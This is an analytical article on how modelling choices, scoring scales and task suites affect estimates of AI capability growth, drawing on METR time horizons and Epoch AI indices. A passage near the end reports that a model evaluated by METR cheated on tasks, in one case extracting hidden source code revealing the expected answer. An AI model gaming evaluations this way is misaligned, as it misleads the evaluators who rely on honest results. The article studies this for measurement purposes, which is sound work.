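In March 2026, METR tested how much its time-horizon estimates depend on reasonable modelling choices. These choices changed the estimate most for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, because METR's task suite has few tasks hard enough to limit that estimate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
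| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |

In the second row, better performance shortens the horizon, which looks paradoxical. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the logistic curve becomes shallower to fit them, which stretches it towards longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. The third row depends heavily on a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

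The last adjustment accounts for variation in human times. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed task lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. The result is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

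METR also compared success curves by leaving out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian found that this shared-steepness curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. Their own curves, which allow difficulty to rise unevenly with human time, predicted better still. This cross-validation helps choose a success curve, but it can't test the growth curve, which is fitted separately.

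Errors in the newest horizons have little effect on the estimated average growth rate but a large effect on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose eight AI models come out at equal intervals, and the horizon doubles each time. If an adjustment lowers only the last horizon by 36%, as the noise adjustment did for Opus 4.6, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a growth rate about 5% lower. A parabola fitted to the same logarithms shows growth slowing between the first model and the last by 38% of the original rate. Adjustments to the newest models can therefore create or hide an apparent change in the pace of growth.

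### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The ranking of growth curves can also depend on the scale of the errors. Soon after METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, one analyst proposed a hyperbola,

h = A/(t₁ − t)^q

where h is the horizon, t is the release date and t₁ is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. With q = 2, its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential. But the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, and then scored both on the horizons.

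Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the horizons keeps proportional errors small, but the curve can miss the newest and longest horizons by many minutes, and those misses dominate a score based on raw errors. When a critic refitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The original analyst accepted the correction. The hyperbola with q = 2 had put t₁, the date when the horizon becomes infinite, in May 2026. That date has passed, and METR's estimates are still finite.

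The critic did not conclude that the exponential was right. A double exponential, which implies much faster future growth, fitted almost as well. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, had a lower error than the exponential, though its extra parameters helped.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue for such a levelling-off. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading AI models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed in June 2025. The sigmoid's RMSE was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

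Refitting the exponential to minimize errors in minutes lowers its RMSE to about 9, so the choice of scale accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The sigmoid, which has one extra parameter, still has smaller raw errors, but its proportional errors can be very large. It puts GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute, while METR had estimated more than five minutes.

METR objects to sigmoids for another reason. The early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. A refit to METR's published horizons puts the ceiling of this sigmoid at roughly 210 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, though its uncertainty interval extended down to 110. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, far more than the change of task suite could explain. These results rule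 out this sigmoid, but *Position*, the later version of the paper, still says that the inflection point has passed.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex curve, which multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning. This curve also levels off, but its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can do little to distinguish the two curves.

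### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted a line with one bend:

score = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before date τ and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 values of τ, fitted the other parameters by least squares each time, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of about 85%.

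| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The lead in AIC corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 for the bend, and the lead in BIC to odds of 5.7 to 1. But AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few points. The standard small-sample correction, which also counts the noise level as a fitted parameter, reduces the AIC odds to about 2 to 1.

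Epoch also used the same data to choose the breakpoint and to test it. If Epoch had fixed the date in advance, the improvement in fit would have a p-value of about 0.007. But it searched through 5,000 dates, which makes it more likely to find a bend by chance. For evenly spaced points with independent errors, allowing for the search raises the p-value to roughly 0.04.

Dependence between successive record-holders would weaken the evidence further. If the 17 points contained only as much information as half that many independent points, the lead in AIC would shrink from 5.2 to 0.6.

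Epoch's bootstrap also leaves the breakpoint's date uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The later slope could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch didn't compare the breakpoint model with one in which growth accelerates smoothly, so the analysis supports faster growth later in the period more strongly than it supports an abrupt change in April 2024.

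Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more demanding comparison. It used ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves:

- a straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models
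- a line with an optional bend
- a line with a logarithmic acceleration term
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

For METR's data, which are already logarithms, the straight line means exponential growth in horizons and the exponential means double-exponential growth.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of three developers. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing straight lines between records. Daily values prevent a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, but they add no measurements.

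To imitate forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later releases, then added one observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their RMSE over the following six months. It then checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of the daily values, would change which curve ranked first.

Three of the four measures showed acceleration under this test. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall, showing that reasoning models brought a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

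Splitting the data by type of model avoids a search for the best date to split at. It doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing a curve and testing it on the same data, because Epoch already knew that scores had risen quickly after reasoning models appeared. The forecasting test helps more, but its windows overlap, so one unusual release can affect many of the forecast errors.

### Errors that two indices can share

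Agreement between METR's horizons and ECI would be stronger evidence if the two measured different things in different ways. Epoch points out that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a similar concern about METR's suite. The kinds of tasks it contains are public, and many of those that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning projects. A developer could lengthen the measured horizon by improving on those kinds of tasks in particular. If the same targeted training raises scores on several benchmarks, their trends can all accelerate together while progress on other work continues at its old pace. WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration,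 which is consistent with this explanation but also with too little early data.

METR's scale may also distort the growth curve, because a horizon can cross the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, from about 2 to 30 minutes, with little gain in ability. On the new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. Much of that rise was within the flat range. The horizon then doubled about every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The flat range may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but not why later growth was still faster than the long-run average.

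### When scoring matters more than sampling error

Statistical intervals for a horizon assume that evaluators agree on what counts as success. METR (2026) had difficulty deciding this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

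| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is more than a year of progress. The 95% interval under the standard rule spans only a factor of eight.

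The scoring rule can also determine which growth curve seems right. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol has a slightly shorter horizon than Claude Opus 4.6, which METR evaluated four months earlier, and an analyst might see a plateau. The same model would suggest a sudden acceleration if cheating counted as success. Discarding attempts that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

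Support for a growth curve can also depend on how the time horizon is defined. METR uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI models' reliability with people's instead. It finds more support for faster-than-exponential growth with that measure than with METR's.

### Data that would separate the curves

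To tell the growth curves apart, evaluators most need longer tasks. In the Bayesian reanalysis, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before the linear one. At the estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear curve would be at about a fifth of a month, or 33 working hours, in November 2027. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two could distinguish these central forecasts. But both horizons are longer than METR's longest tasks, which take no more than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

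Adding long tasks narrows the estimates. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new tasks also need reliable human completion times, because METR (2026) warns that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. With four independent successful timings per task, about 80% of the averages would be within a factor of 1.6 of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timing.

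Before companies withdraw old AI models, evaluators also need to run enough of them on each new suite to distinguish a change in the tasks from a change in growth. Measures from outside programming and mathematics would help show whether an acceleration is general, especially if they shared no tasks or scoring method with METR's suite.

Analysts could publish their curves, breakpoints and rule for handling cheating before the next evaluations, and compare the forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Each later AI model would provide a data point that wasn't used to fit the curves, though not a fully independent one. The exponential and the two-sigmoid curve of Ge and colleagues are good candidates because their forecasts begin to diverge after July 2026. METR's current task suite can't test them at time horizons above 16 hours, because METR considers its measurements in that range unreliable.
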